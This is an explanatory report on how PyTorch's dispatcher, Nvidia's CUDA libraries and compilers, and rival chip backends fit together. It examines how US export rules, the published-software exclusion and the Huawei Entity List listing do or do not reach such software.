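# Why Open Machine-Learning Frameworks and Nvidia's CUDA Complicate Export Controls on AI

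## How a machine-learning program reaches a chip, and what export law can reach

Export controls limit what a country's companies and residents may send abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance. Most AI developers use chips from the American company Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) were originally designed for computer graphics.

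The software that AI chips need falls into two parts with different owners. Developers write their models in a framework, a software library for building, training and running them. The two best-known frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change them. On an Nvidia GPU, the framework passes its arithmetic to CUDA, Nvidia's platform (language, compiler, libraries and runtime) for programming its GPUs. CUDA is free to download, but Nvidia keeps most of its source code closed and sets the licence terms. A government that wants to restrict AI software has to specify which of these pieces it means and determine whether anyone still controls that piece well enough to withhold it.

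### From Python to the dispatcher

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), GPUs suit AI better than ordinary processors because they split this multiplication among many small units that work at the same time. In PyTorch, a programmer multiplies two matrices by writing `C = torch.mm(A, B)`, where A and B are tensors (PyTorch's word for arrays of numbers) already in the GPU's memory.

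Python is too slow for the arithmetic, so the line only calls compiled code. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces a similar operation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and reports that such an operation typically passes through more than 20 intermediate C++ function calls. An early call checks the argument types and converts the Python objects into C++ objects. Execution then reaches the dispatcher, the part of PyTorch that selects the code for a given operation on given data.

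*How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (Orenstein, 2026) starts with the simplest design, which has no dispatcher. Each kind of chip has its own complete set of operations, and the program picks one set at the start. This design breaks down because a program can use two kinds of chip at once, someone may want to add an operation or a chip later, and some chips lack operations that others have. Orenstein's toy dispatcher instead goes through a list of backends, the parts of a framework that each carry out its operations on one kind of chip, and uses the first one that can handle the operation.

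PyTorch's dispatcher uses a table in which each entry pairs an operation with a dispatch key, a label such as CPU or CUDA, and points to a function. Every tensor carries a set of these keys. PyTorch's *Operator Registration* (2025) lists the keys for a tensor on an Nvidia GPU as CUDA, ADInplaceOrView, AutogradCUDA and AutocastCUDA, in rising order of priority, so the dispatcher starts with the last. If the programmer has turned autocast on, its handler converts the inputs of a matrix multiplication to 16-bit numbers, which the chip multiplies faster than 32-bit ones. The autograd handler then records what PyTorch will need to compute gradients, the quantities used to adjust a model during training. After each handler runs, the dispatcher masks its key and repeats the lookup, until only the CUDA key remains.

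All of this is public source code. A text file in the PyTorch repository, `native_functions.yaml`, lists every built-in operation with its arguments and the backends that supply code for it, and the build system generates most of the connecting code from this file. PyTorch's licence lets anyone redistribute the framework as source or binary, modified or not, if they keep the copyright notice and licence conditions attached. The PyTorch Foundation's charter places the code base with a legal entity called PyTorch a Series of LF Projects, LLC, under the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit. The PyTorch Foundation is governed by its members, which include Chinese companies. According to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon each gained a seat on the governing board in September 2026,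 and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023. TensorFlow, which Google started, is also public, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

### Kernels, libraries and PTX

The CUDA key leads to a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator chip. For matrix multiplication, a thread on PyTorch's discussion forum, *How at::mm works?*, traces the calls from `mm` to the PyTorch function `mm_out_cuda`, then to `addmm_out_cuda`, and then into cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of linear-algebra kernels. A companion library, cuDNN, holds kernels for other neural-network operations such as convolutions, which image models use heavily. PyTorch is open source, but Nvidia distributes both libraries as compiled files without the source code, free of charge and under its own licence.

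PyTorch also has its own CUDA kernels, and their source is public. Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, where volunteers review the licences of new packages for the Linux distribution, lists several CUDA files in PyTorch under BSD licences, which let anyone copy and reuse the code. But the source must be compiled before it can run on a GPU, usually with Nvidia's nvcc.

nvcc works in two stages. It first translates the CUDA source into PTX, an intermediate, assembly-like code that Nvidia defines for an imaginary processor, and then translates the PTX into machine code for a real one. In an example from Nvidia's *NVCC*, one source file becomes PTX for the virtual architecture `compute_80`, and that PTX becomes machine code for two actual GPU designs, `sm_86` and `sm_89`. A developer can ship several machine-code versions and the PTX together in a single "fat binary". The PTX is there for GPUs that do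 not exist yet. As Nvidia explains in *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*, it is what lets an old program run on new hardware: if the file holds no machine code for the GPU in the computer, a compiler inside the driver translates the PTX on the spot. Nvidia compiles cuBLAS before shipping it, so a programmer who only calls `torch.mm` never sees these steps.

PTX is the Nvidia layer most open to outsiders. Nvidia publishes its specification and, in *The CUDA platform*, invites compilers for other languages to produce PTX and let Nvidia's tools translate it to machine code. Triton, a kernel language from OpenAI, and LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit that many programming languages share, both do this. Developers can therefore avoid nvcc, but avoiding the translator from PTX to machine code is much harder. Nvidia keeps it closed, and in practice AI programs for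 Nvidia GPUs either pass through it or contain machine code that it produced earlier.

The driver then loads the machine code onto the GPU. Nvidia published the source of the part that sits inside the Linux kernel in 2022 but keeps the rest closed, including the PTX compiler. On the chip, the multiplication runs mostly on Tensor Cores, special units that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that in one clock cycle, a first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third, which takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications, each with an addition. A good GPU kernel has to cut A and B into blocks of the size these units accept and load them from memory fast enough to keep the units busy.

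### The same line on an AMD or Huawei chip

The same Python line works on a GPU from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and AMD's version of PyTorch even keeps the device name "cuda". The dispatcher and autograd also stay the same, as do many of the kernel files, because PyTorch's developers compile much of the same source for both companies' chips. Supermodel Tools' *gemm_and_bias Class*, part of an index of PyTorch's source code, shows a matrix-multiplication function in the file `CUDABlas.cpp` with a separate branch for ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Little carries over at the lower levels, where AMD's libraries replace cuBLAS, AMD's compiler replaces nvcc, and the code never becomes PTX. Most of ROCm is open source.

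Huawei connects its Ascend AI chips to PyTorch through an add-on. PyTorch reserves a dispatch key, PrivateUse1, for chips that its code base does not support. A chip maker writes kernels, registers them under that key and distributes the result as an add-on. PyTorch's *Accelerator Integration* (2025) recommends this method because a company can use it "without modifying upstream code" and without waiting for community review. In the forum thread *Example of PRIVATEUSE1 for custome device*, a poster cites the Ascend add-on as an example. Huawei publishes instructions for registering an Ascend kernel so that PyTorch can call it. The programmer changes the device name to "npu", and CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, handles the operations below PyTorch's dispatcher.

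### How many operations a backend needs

PyTorch has more than 3,500 built-in operators, including variants of the same operation, according to its registration guide. An older PyTorch tutorial, written when the count was above 1,600, already called it "unrealistic" for outside backends to keep up with the growth.

The guide's required minimum is much smaller, at 12 operators plus a fallback that sends everything else to the computer's ordinary processor. The 12 create tensors, view them in other shapes, resize them, copy them between devices and read out single values, but none of them adds or multiplies. A backend with only these operators will run `torch.mm(A, B)` correctly, but the ordinary processor will do the multiplying and the rival chip will only store the numbers. Whether a rival chip is usable therefore depends on which operators have fast kernels, and the number of operators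 is a poor guide to that.

Newer compilers reduce the count by a different method. Ordinary PyTorch runs one operation at a time, but `torch.compile`, introduced with PyTorch 2 in 2023, captures a longer stretch of the program as a graph and rewrites the graph before running it. At launch, according to PyTorch's *Get Started*, more than 2,000 operators, counting variants, reduced to about 250 low-level primitives, or to about 750 if a chip maker preferred operators closer to the originals. TorchInductor, the default compiler for `torch.compile`, translates programs into an internal language of about 50 operators and generates Triton code from it for GPUs. The "core" list that PyTorch now maintains for backends has about 190 entries, according to PyTorch's *IRs* (2022).

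XLA, the open-source compiler that Google built for TensorFlow, does something similar. It translates a program into a graph of roughly a hundred kinds of high-level operations and fuses neighbouring ones so that the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. A backend for the target chip then turns the graph into machine code. JAX, another Google framework, also uses XLA, so a chip maker that supports XLA's operations can support both frameworks. On Nvidia GPUs, XLA produces PTX through LLVM and can still call cuBLAS and cuDNN for the heaviest work. On Google's AI chips, the TPUs, it uses no part of CUDA.

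Matrix multiplication benefits least from this reduction. It remains a separate operator, `mm`, on PyTorch's core list, and TorchInductor handles it with ready-made templates rather than relying on its 50-operator language. PyTorch's source file for the operation, *mm.py*, uses templates written in Triton and others from CUTLASS, a collection of matrix-multiplication code from Nvidia, and CK, AMD's equivalent. In its slowest and most thorough mode, the compiler times these templates and the ordinary library call against each other and keeps the fastest. The compiler thus saves a chip maker from writing thousands of minor kernels, but the chip maker must still write the few that take most of the computing time.

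### Why lock-in sits below the framework

Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a platform, which keeps users on it even when rivals exist. PyTorch creates little lock-in between chips, since switching may require only a new device name in the program. The difficulty appears when the program runs slowly on the new chip, or stops because some operation has no kernel for it.

Fast kernels depend on the details of a particular chip, which keep changing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. Because computing power has outgrown memory, a kernel tuned for an older GPU would leave much of a newer one idle. Later Tensor Cores also accept larger blocks and new number formats that older kernels do not use. Nvidia does this retuning inside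 cuBLAS and cuDNN, and PyTorch users receive it as a library update. A competitor has to match years of this work while Nvidia continues it. A laboratory that switches to the competitor's chips must also port any CUDA kernels it has written.

The market evidence is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The same study found that the best GPUs from AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's performance lead, but not enough to cause a major shift in the market. The study does not cover CUDA, so it cannot separate the effect of software from that of supply or price.

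Triton and the compilers built on it work against lock-in, since one Triton program can run on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. PyTorch's developers tested `torch.compile` on 163 open-source models, adding one line of code to each. It worked on 93% of them, and the models trained 43% faster on Nvidia's A100 GPU. But at launch TorchInductor, the compiler behind `torch.compile`, supported only CPUs and two generations of Nvidia GPU. Developers tend to tune portable tools first and best for the chips that most people already own.

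### What export law can attach to

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The first question is whether an item is "subject to the EAR". Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content. That share is 25% of the value for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed countries, though for some items any amount is enough. Some items are excluded, and the exclusion for "published" software matters most to open frameworks. An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence, because the licence requirements come from other parts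 of the rules.

The foreign direct product rule extends this jurisdiction to goods that may contain no American parts. It covers certain foreign-made items that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea use American machines and design software, so the rule lets BIS regulate chips that never enter the United States.

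BIS puts the items it controls on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose letter shows what kind of item it covers: A for equipment and components, D for software, and E for technology, meaning know-how. Encryption, for example, has entries 5A002, 5D002 and 5E002. Software can be listed like any other item, and encryption software has been for decades. The main entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are called EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

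The list sets controls by item. BIS can also set them by destination, such as the countries of Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. It can set them by user, through the Entity List, which names organisations to which an exporter needs a licence to send items subject to the EAR. It can also set them by use, whoever the buyer is. Some provisions combine all four. One removes the minimum-content threshold for certain chip-making machines that contain a US-origin chip. It applies when a machine is going to organisations with a particular mark on the Entity List, or to a facility in Macau or a D:5 country when there is "knowledge" that the machine will help to produce advanced chips.

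All four have a fairly plain meaning for a machine shipped to a known address. But when someone downloads a file from a public server, the server's operator may see little more than an internet address, which gives no reliable information about the user and none about how they will use the file.

### Measuring a chip

For AI chips BIS settled the question of definition with a number. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote entry 3A090 after companies complained that the 2022 version was too complex, and the new text rests on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

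TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication and one addition each), in trillions per second, summed over all its processing units. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chip makers do on their data sheets. The bit length is the number of bits used to store each number, for example 16.

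Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has 432 Tensor Cores. Each performs 256 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second. Together they perform 432 × 256 × 1.41 billion, or about 156 trillion, multiply-accumulates per second, which gives the chip a TPP of 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. With 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many per second, but the bit length is half as long, so the TPP is the same. A chip maker therefore gains nothing under the rule by reporting its chip's speed in a different number format.

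The 2023 text covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which narrowly includes the A100. It also covers smaller chips with enough performance per square millimetre, a test meant to stop buyers from combining many modest chips in place of one large one. BIS adopted a presumption that it would refuse licences to export covered chips to China. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that later policy changes could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled countries from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

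TPP describes what the hardware could do at its theoretical peak. Two chips with the same TPP may multiply the same matrices at very different speeds if one has cuBLAS behind it and the other a library that is a year old. It is hard to see what the equivalent number for a kernel library would be. The layers of software also differ in who could withhold them, and in how much work it takes to replace them:

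| Layer | Owner or host | Openness | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's Python interface and dispatcher | Linux Foundation hosts the project; contributors wrote it | Public source, BSD-style licence | No replacement needed: the same code serves Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips |
| TensorFlow and XLA | Google started both | Public source, Apache 2.0 licence | No replacement needed: a chip maker adds a backend |
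| CUDA kernels inside PyTorch | PyTorch's contributors | Public source, BSD licences | AMD reuses much of the source; Huawei writes its own kernels |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Nvidia | Closed; free download under Nvidia's licence | Rivals have their own libraries, and matching the speed takes years |
| nvcc compiler | Nvidia | Closed; free download under Nvidia's licence | LLVM and Triton can also produce PTX |
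| PTX | Nvidia | Public specification | Other companies' chips do not need it |
| PTX translator and GPU driver | Nvidia | Closed, apart from the driver's Linux kernel part | No practical substitute for AI work on an Nvidia GPU; other chips have their own |

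## PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei: published code outside the export rules

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which barred American suppliers from selling it chips and software without a licence from BIS. Huawei's engineers kept downloading PyTorch, which Facebook started, and Google's TensorFlow. This was legal because the Entity List applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published software is not.

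### What the listing covers

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List effective 16 May 2019, then 46 more affiliates that August and another 38 in August 2020. Twenty-two of the 38 names in BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) are units of Huawei Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies. BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) cites, as grounds for the original listing, a US indictment that accuses Huawei of providing prohibited financial services to Iran and obstructing the investigation.

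Since then, anyone who sends a listed Huawei company an item subject to the EAR, even an EAR99 item, has needed a licence. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

According to the same FAQ, "Items not subject to the EAR are not subject to the Entity List's requirements." Huawei's place on the Entity List therefore matters for PyTorch only if PyTorch is subject to the EAR.

### Why published software falls outside

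The EAR define "export" so broadly that open-source projects need an exclusion. The Linux Foundation's *US Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains that a developer exports software by making it available for people outside the United States to download. Without an exclusion, PyTorch's maintainers would be exporting to Huawei every time they updated their public repository.

Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR excludes "published" information and software from the regulations. Under section 734.7, unclassified software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include making software available in libraries open to the public, distributing it at conferences that any interested person may attend, and posting it on a public website.

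PyTorch and TensorFlow are on public websites, so the only doubt concerns their licences. Both are copyrighted, and both licences set conditions. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) settles this in a question and answer stating that copyright protections are not restrictions on further dissemination. PyTorch's licence sets conditions on how people pass the code on, but does not limit whom they may pass it to.

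Section 734.7 has no equivalent of the TPP threshold for chips, so software can count as published however powerful it is. Software sold by subscription can also count, as long as anyone may subscribe. A program that is free to download can still fail the test if its licence forbids users to pass it on.

The exclusion covers the public code but not automatically what people make from it. The Linux Foundation's *Understanding Open Source Technology & US Export Controls* (2020) warns that companies that keep their changes to a project's code closed must assess their own compliance. An American company that tuned a private version of PyTorch for Huawei would therefore need a licence to deliver it, although Huawei could download the original freely.

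### Two kinds of published file that stay under control

Section 734.7 has two exceptions. BIS added the one for firearms in January 2020, when it took over the export control of many ordinary guns from the State Department. Under this exception, a file for making a firearm, or the frame or receiver that forms its core, stays subject to the EAR if someone posts it on the internet in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The exception doesn't cover an ordinary drawing of the same part, which a person would have to interpret.

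The other exception, for encryption software under ECCN 5D002, now has little effect on most open projects. According to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, encryption source code is not subject to the EAR if it is publicly available and uses standard, public methods. If the methods are non-standard, meaning secret or proprietary and not adopted by a recognised standards body, the developer must also email the code or its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency.

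BIS can therefore narrow the exclusion quickly by amending its own regulations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, exempts such rules from the usual requirement of prior notice and public comment. BIS relied on that exemption for *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), which took effect on the day it was published.

### Bernstein, Junger and the retreat of 2000

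Encryption was once a much larger exception to the exclusion for published software. Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption products as munitions. President Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and ordered it to control the software for its function, regardless of any information it also conveyed. The exclusion would have freed any program that its author posted online from these controls, so the department stopped applying it to encryption software.

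As a result, the EAR still exclude a printed book of encryption source code, while the same code in electronic form may be covered. Peter Junger, who taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website and feared that the rules might keep foreign students out of his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), he sued after officials decided that he could export a printed book chapter containing the code but would need a licence for the electronic version if it held controlled software.

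Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who also wanted to distribute encryption software, had already brought a similar case in California and won 2–1 before a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court in May 1999 (*Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). The majority found that the export rules made scientists obtain a licence before publishing, gave officials unlimited discretion over the decision, and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. It held that this was a prior restraint, a government veto on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow.

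The reasoning depended on the fact that people read source code. Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of it to mathematicians' use of equations. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, quotes her description of Bernstein's code as "text intended for human understanding, albeit in a specialized language". Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, arguing that people may occasionally use encryption code to express something, but that this does not make exporting it an expressive act.

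In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed the rules to let people post encryption source code publicly without prior review, as long as they told the government where it was. The larger group never ruled on the question.

That April, the Sixth Circuit ruled in Junger's appeal that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The trial court had found encryption source code not expressive enough for constitutional protection. The appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration in light of the new rules and left open whether national security could outweigh that protection.

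The two cases did less to establish that code is speech than is often claimed. The Bernstein opinion has no force as precedent. Junger binds federal courts only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and it leaves open how much regulation the First Amendment rules out. The government gave up most of the control before any court forced it to. In 2016 BIS went further and removed published encryption source code from the EAR, subject to the email notice, and in 2021 it limited the notice to non-standard methods.

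### Android: the open base without Google's services

Huawei's phones offer a direct comparison, because the same listing affected a product that was partly open and partly closed. Google publishes the base of Android, its phone operating system, as open source. It keeps the Play Store, Gmail, Maps and YouTube closed and licenses them to phone makers. Google Play Services, a background program that many third-party apps use for notifications and location, is also closed.

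Huawei kept Android's open-source base. BIS also issued a temporary licence in May 2019 that let American companies continue to supply updates for Huawei's existing phones, as LexBlog (2019) reported. The licence did not cover new models, and the Mate 30, which Huawei launched in September 2019, ran Android without Google's own apps or services.

Losing Google's services mattered little in China, where they were already unavailable. Elsewhere, buyers had no Play Store, and some apps that relied on Google Play Services lost functions or did not work. The research firm Canalys estimated that in the second quarter of 2020 Huawei's phone shipments were 27% lower than a year earlier outside China and 8% higher in China. The pandemic makes these figures hard to interpret, but it hit other phone makers too, and losing Google's services would produce a gap between the two markets. The much deeper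 fall that followed is poor evidence about the effect of losing software, because in August 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule and cut Huawei off from most advanced chips.

Huawei responded by building its own app store, AppGallery, its own background services, and an operating system, HarmonyOS. The first phone versions of HarmonyOS reused Android's open code and ran Android apps, so Huawei didn't have to persuade every developer at once to support a new system. Huawei did not release a version that dropped Android apps until late 2024.

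The control also created a problem for people who already owned Huawei phones. Companies told BIS that without software patches, these users, including Americans, would be exposed to attack. BIS let the temporary licence lapse in August 2020 but replaced it with a narrower, permanent permission for cybersecurity work.

Google could withhold its services because each phone maker needed a contract with it and the services ran partly on its servers. PyTorch and TensorFlow do not depend on closed services like these at the framework level, and a copy of PyTorch runs without connecting to anyone's servers. The software Huawei lacked for AI was fast kernels for its own chips, which it could write itself.

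### Public code and private help

The listing still restricts what Americans may do for Huawei's engineers, and open-source organisations had to work out within days what it allowed. On 23 May 2019 the Linux Foundation (2019) announced that published software was not subject to the EAR and had no connection with Huawei's listing. It said the same of training, membership fees, attendance at meetings and collaboration on open-source code. The Eclipse Foundation (2019), another host of open-source projects, published an almost identical list four days later, except that it referred to attending "open" meetings.

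In August 2019, after receiving many questions about technical bodies in which Huawei took part, BIS issued its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities*. The opinion concerned groups that write technical standards, but its reasoning rested on section 734.7. If a listed Huawei company was involved, Americans needed a licence to disclose unpublished technology subject to the EAR in a closed working group, a private video call, an email or a restricted document store. They could share drafts without a licence if the drafts' authors meant to publish them.

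BIS rescinded the opinion in June 2020, less than a year after issuing it. American companies had become wary of standards meetings that Huawei attended, and BIS concluded that this was weakening American influence. It let companies share low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations without a licence. BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended this to software and to every company on the list, provided that the participants intended to publish the resulting standard. Private one-to-one technical discussions outside standards work still need a licence.

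Developing PyTorch is mostly not standards work, so the ordinary rule applies to it. If a Huawei engineer asks on PyTorch's public issue tracker why an Ascend kernel gives wrong results, and an American maintainer answers there, the answer is available to everyone and so is published. If the maintainer instead gives unpublished technical advice on a private call, that releases technology to a listed company and would need a licence even if the technology were only EAR99. The Linux Foundation's later *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* urges projects to keep technical conversations public, because private exchanges may not meet the EAR's test for publication.

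Business dealings raise fewer problems. BIS's FAQ confirms that Huawei's listing does not limit payments, so its membership of the PyTorch Foundation is not in itself a breach. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* treats event planning, marketing and meetings about business as outside the regulations because they transfer no technology.

Private help is also easier to police than downloads because it involves identifiable people, employers and often contracts, and may leave emails or calendar entries as evidence. Controls can restrict people's participation in a project without restricting access to its code. In October 2024, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, removed about a dozen Russians from the list of official maintainers, citing compliance requirements, but the source code remained as available in Russia as before. The pressure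 to remove them came from financial sanctions, which are separate from the EAR.

### What a ban on PyTorch would need

To stop Huawei from obtaining PyTorch, BIS would have to add a third exception to section 734.7. This would be legally simple for Huawei alone, because without the exclusion for published code PyTorch would be at least an EAR99 item, and Huawei's listing already requires a licence for those. A ban covering all of China would also need an entry on the Commerce Control List with a technical description of the software.

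To control a framework such as PyTorch, BIS would have to define which software it meant. It wrote a narrow definition in January 2020, when it imposed a control on software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. The Linux Foundation's 2020 paper explains that the software had to do four things: let users mark objects through a graphical interface, standardise the examples for scale, colour and rotation, train a particular type of network on them, and then find similar objects in new images. PyTorch can do the training but is not a specialised tool with the other three functions. A definition wide enough to catch it, such as "software for training neural networks", would also catch TensorFlow, JAX, a great deal of university teaching material and the small training programs that a student can write in a few hundred lines.

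A licence requirement for supplying PyTorch to Huawei would immediately raise a free-speech objection. A public repository cannot screen its readers by employer, so the requirement would in practice apply to publishing PyTorch at all, which is the kind of scheme the Bernstein panel objected to. The government could reply that PyTorch is a tool, that the courts left the national-security question open in Junger, and that judges usually defer to the executive on exports, as Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls*. Both sides could also cite the law's treatment of code, since *Code as Speech* points out that the same source code can be copyrighted like a book and patented like a machine.

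Huawei could compile the public source itself if the government banned only the compiled packages that most users install. The government might try such a ban to avoid the argument, since Fletcher's reasoning depended on people reading the code.

Even if a ban survived in court, thousands of complete copies of PyTorch would already exist outside the United States, because anyone who clones its repository normally receives the entire history. The EAR follow US-origin items abroad, so BIS could require a Chinese university to get a licence before giving its copy to Huawei, but it would have little chance of finding out about the transfer. The European Union's regulations have a similar exclusion for software "in the public domain", so a mirror hosted there would not break the EU's export rules for ordinary published software.

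The export rules are also hard to apply to forks, the independent versions that developers start from an existing code base. If Chinese developers copied PyTorch and rewrote it over several years, whether their version was still subject to the EAR might depend on the 25% threshold for controlled American content. Under the regulations, exporters calculate that share from market prices, comparable sales or production costs, but PyTorch is free and its contributors come from many countries. An exporter would have to estimate what the code would have cost to write, and a Chinese developer has no reason to do so.

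The foundation behind RISC-V, an open design standard for processors, decided in 2019 to move from the United States to Switzerland because some members feared future trade restrictions.

### The case for narrowing the exclusion

The argument for a narrower exclusion is that, if the United States wants to slow China's military use of AI, it is odd to withhold chips while American engineers publicly improve the software that makes rival chips easier to use. For example, PyTorch reserves a dispatch key for outside chips, which saves Huawei from maintaining a separate framework. Cremean raises the broader security concern that AI offers countries without sophisticated armed forces a cheap way to improve the weapons they have.

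Supporters of a ban could also accept that old copies would survive but argue that updates matter more. New models, number formats and compilers arrive every few months, and a fork without new American contributions might fall behind. This argument is stronger than one that relies on recovering code already in China.

Updates to an open framework are public too, so maintainers could keep them from Huawei only by putting development behind accounts and identity checks and changing the licence to stop users passing the code on. American universities and start-ups would then lose the open framework along with Huawei. Chinese companies would have a reason to pool their work on a common fork, and several already employ engineers who know PyTorch's internals. BIS made a similar judgement about technical standards in 2022, deciding that losing American participation was a greater security threat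 than releasing low-level technology to companies on the Entity List.

Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. Cremean still wants regulators to keep reviewing the question and to write any future control narrowly. The firearms exception is one model, since it covers files that do a specific dangerous thing when loaded into a machine. General-purpose frameworks do not fit that model, but software for a particular military task might. BIS has so far been reluctant to control even that kind of software once it is published. Its 2020 control covered a narrowly defined type of image-analysis software with an obvious military use, but left published versions outside the rules. Its January 2025 control on AI model weights also exempted open weights.

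## CUDA: what a restriction on it would have to say

Nvidia can withhold CUDA, unlike PyTorch, whose licence lets everyone pass it on. The US government could order Nvidia to withhold CUDA, but the order would have to cover the software behind its data-centre GPUs without covering the largely identical software in an ordinary gaming laptop. The current export rules contain no wording that makes this distinction.

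### What the licence allows

The CUDA Toolkit, a free package for developers, includes the nvcc compiler, cuBLAS and other libraries, debugging tools and documentation. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence agreement that covers both the toolkit and the GPU driver, is much more restrictive than PyTorch's licence. Users may install the software, change its sample code and build listed libraries into their own applications, provided those applications have substantial functions of their own. They may not sell, rent, transfer or distribute the toolkit as a stand-alone product.

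These limits matter because, under section 734.7 of the EAR, whether software counts as published depends on restrictions on passing it on. The case that CUDA counts as published is stronger than these limits suggest. Nvidia posts the toolkit on a public website and does not vet the people who download it. The ban on copying is not decisive either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security disregards ordinary copyright protections, just as a newspaper is still published even though its readers may not reprint it.

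CUDA's licence goes further than copyright, though. Someone who buys a book may lend, sell or give away their copy, but a CUDA user may not. A company may let its employees and contractors use the toolkit, but only from its own secure network. Users also promise not to send the software to any country where US export law prohibits sending it.

Nvidia's 2020 CUDA licence lets users copy and redistribute the parts of the toolkit designed exclusively for Linux, as long as they leave the files unmodified and the recipients follow the same agreement, including its export clause. The 2026 edition keeps this permission. Most AI servers run Linux, so the version of CUDA that matters most for AI is also the easiest to pass on legally, which complicates a restriction.

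CUDA probably does not count as published, which would make it subject to the EAR. Nvidia also describes it in its licence as subject to US export laws. Under the regulations, only BIS can decide the question. Anyone may ask it for an advisory opinion, but there appears to be no public ruling on CUDA. If Nvidia released the toolkit under an open-source licence like PyTorch's, the toolkit would fall outside the EAR unless BIS wrote a new exception to keep it covered.

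### How Nvidia classifies it

Whether exporters of CUDA need a licence depends largely on its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which Nvidia does not make easy to find. Nvidia's *export regulations* page has a search box that returns the classifications of up to 25 part numbers at a time, but the page itself lists no code for the toolkit or the driver. Nvidia also does not guarantee the codes it supplies.

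Customers have asked on Nvidia's developer forum for the export classification codes of CUDA software. In *Can anyone tell me the ECCN number of below S/W?*, someone exporting a small Nvidia computer board asked for the CUDA 6.0 toolkit's code and eventually guessed 5D002, the encryption entry, because Linux includes encryption. In *Export Control Classification Number*, Singla asked about the cuDNN 7 library on behalf of ExxonMobil's software licence team, and included a list of questions so that the company could classify the library itself if Nvidia had not. Nvidia has given EAR99 as the code for at least one CUDA-based package, used to run mobile-phone networks, but that does not settle the code for the toolkit.

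In practice, Nvidia supplies CUDA to ordinary Chinese users, and NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) is available on its Chinese website. The licence asks users to confirm that they are not in a country "currently embargoed by the U.S." Nvidia evidently does not read this as including China, which is under a U.S. arms embargo.

### The software entries in the chip rules

The October 2022 rule on AI chips and its 2023 revision also control some software. What the entries cover depends on three terms that the EAR define separately. "Development" covers the stages before mass production, such as design and prototypes. "Production" covers manufacture, assembly and testing. "Use" covers operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the finished product.

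According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text as of August 2026, ECCN 3D001 covers software "specially designed" for the development or production of the most advanced AI chips, listed in 3A090, among other items. ECCN 4D090 does the same for computers and components in 4A090, the entry for machines that contain such chips. Neither entry mentions use. Software written to test AI chips as they leave the production line could fall under 3D001, but CUDA runs on chips that are already designed and made, so neither entry covers it.

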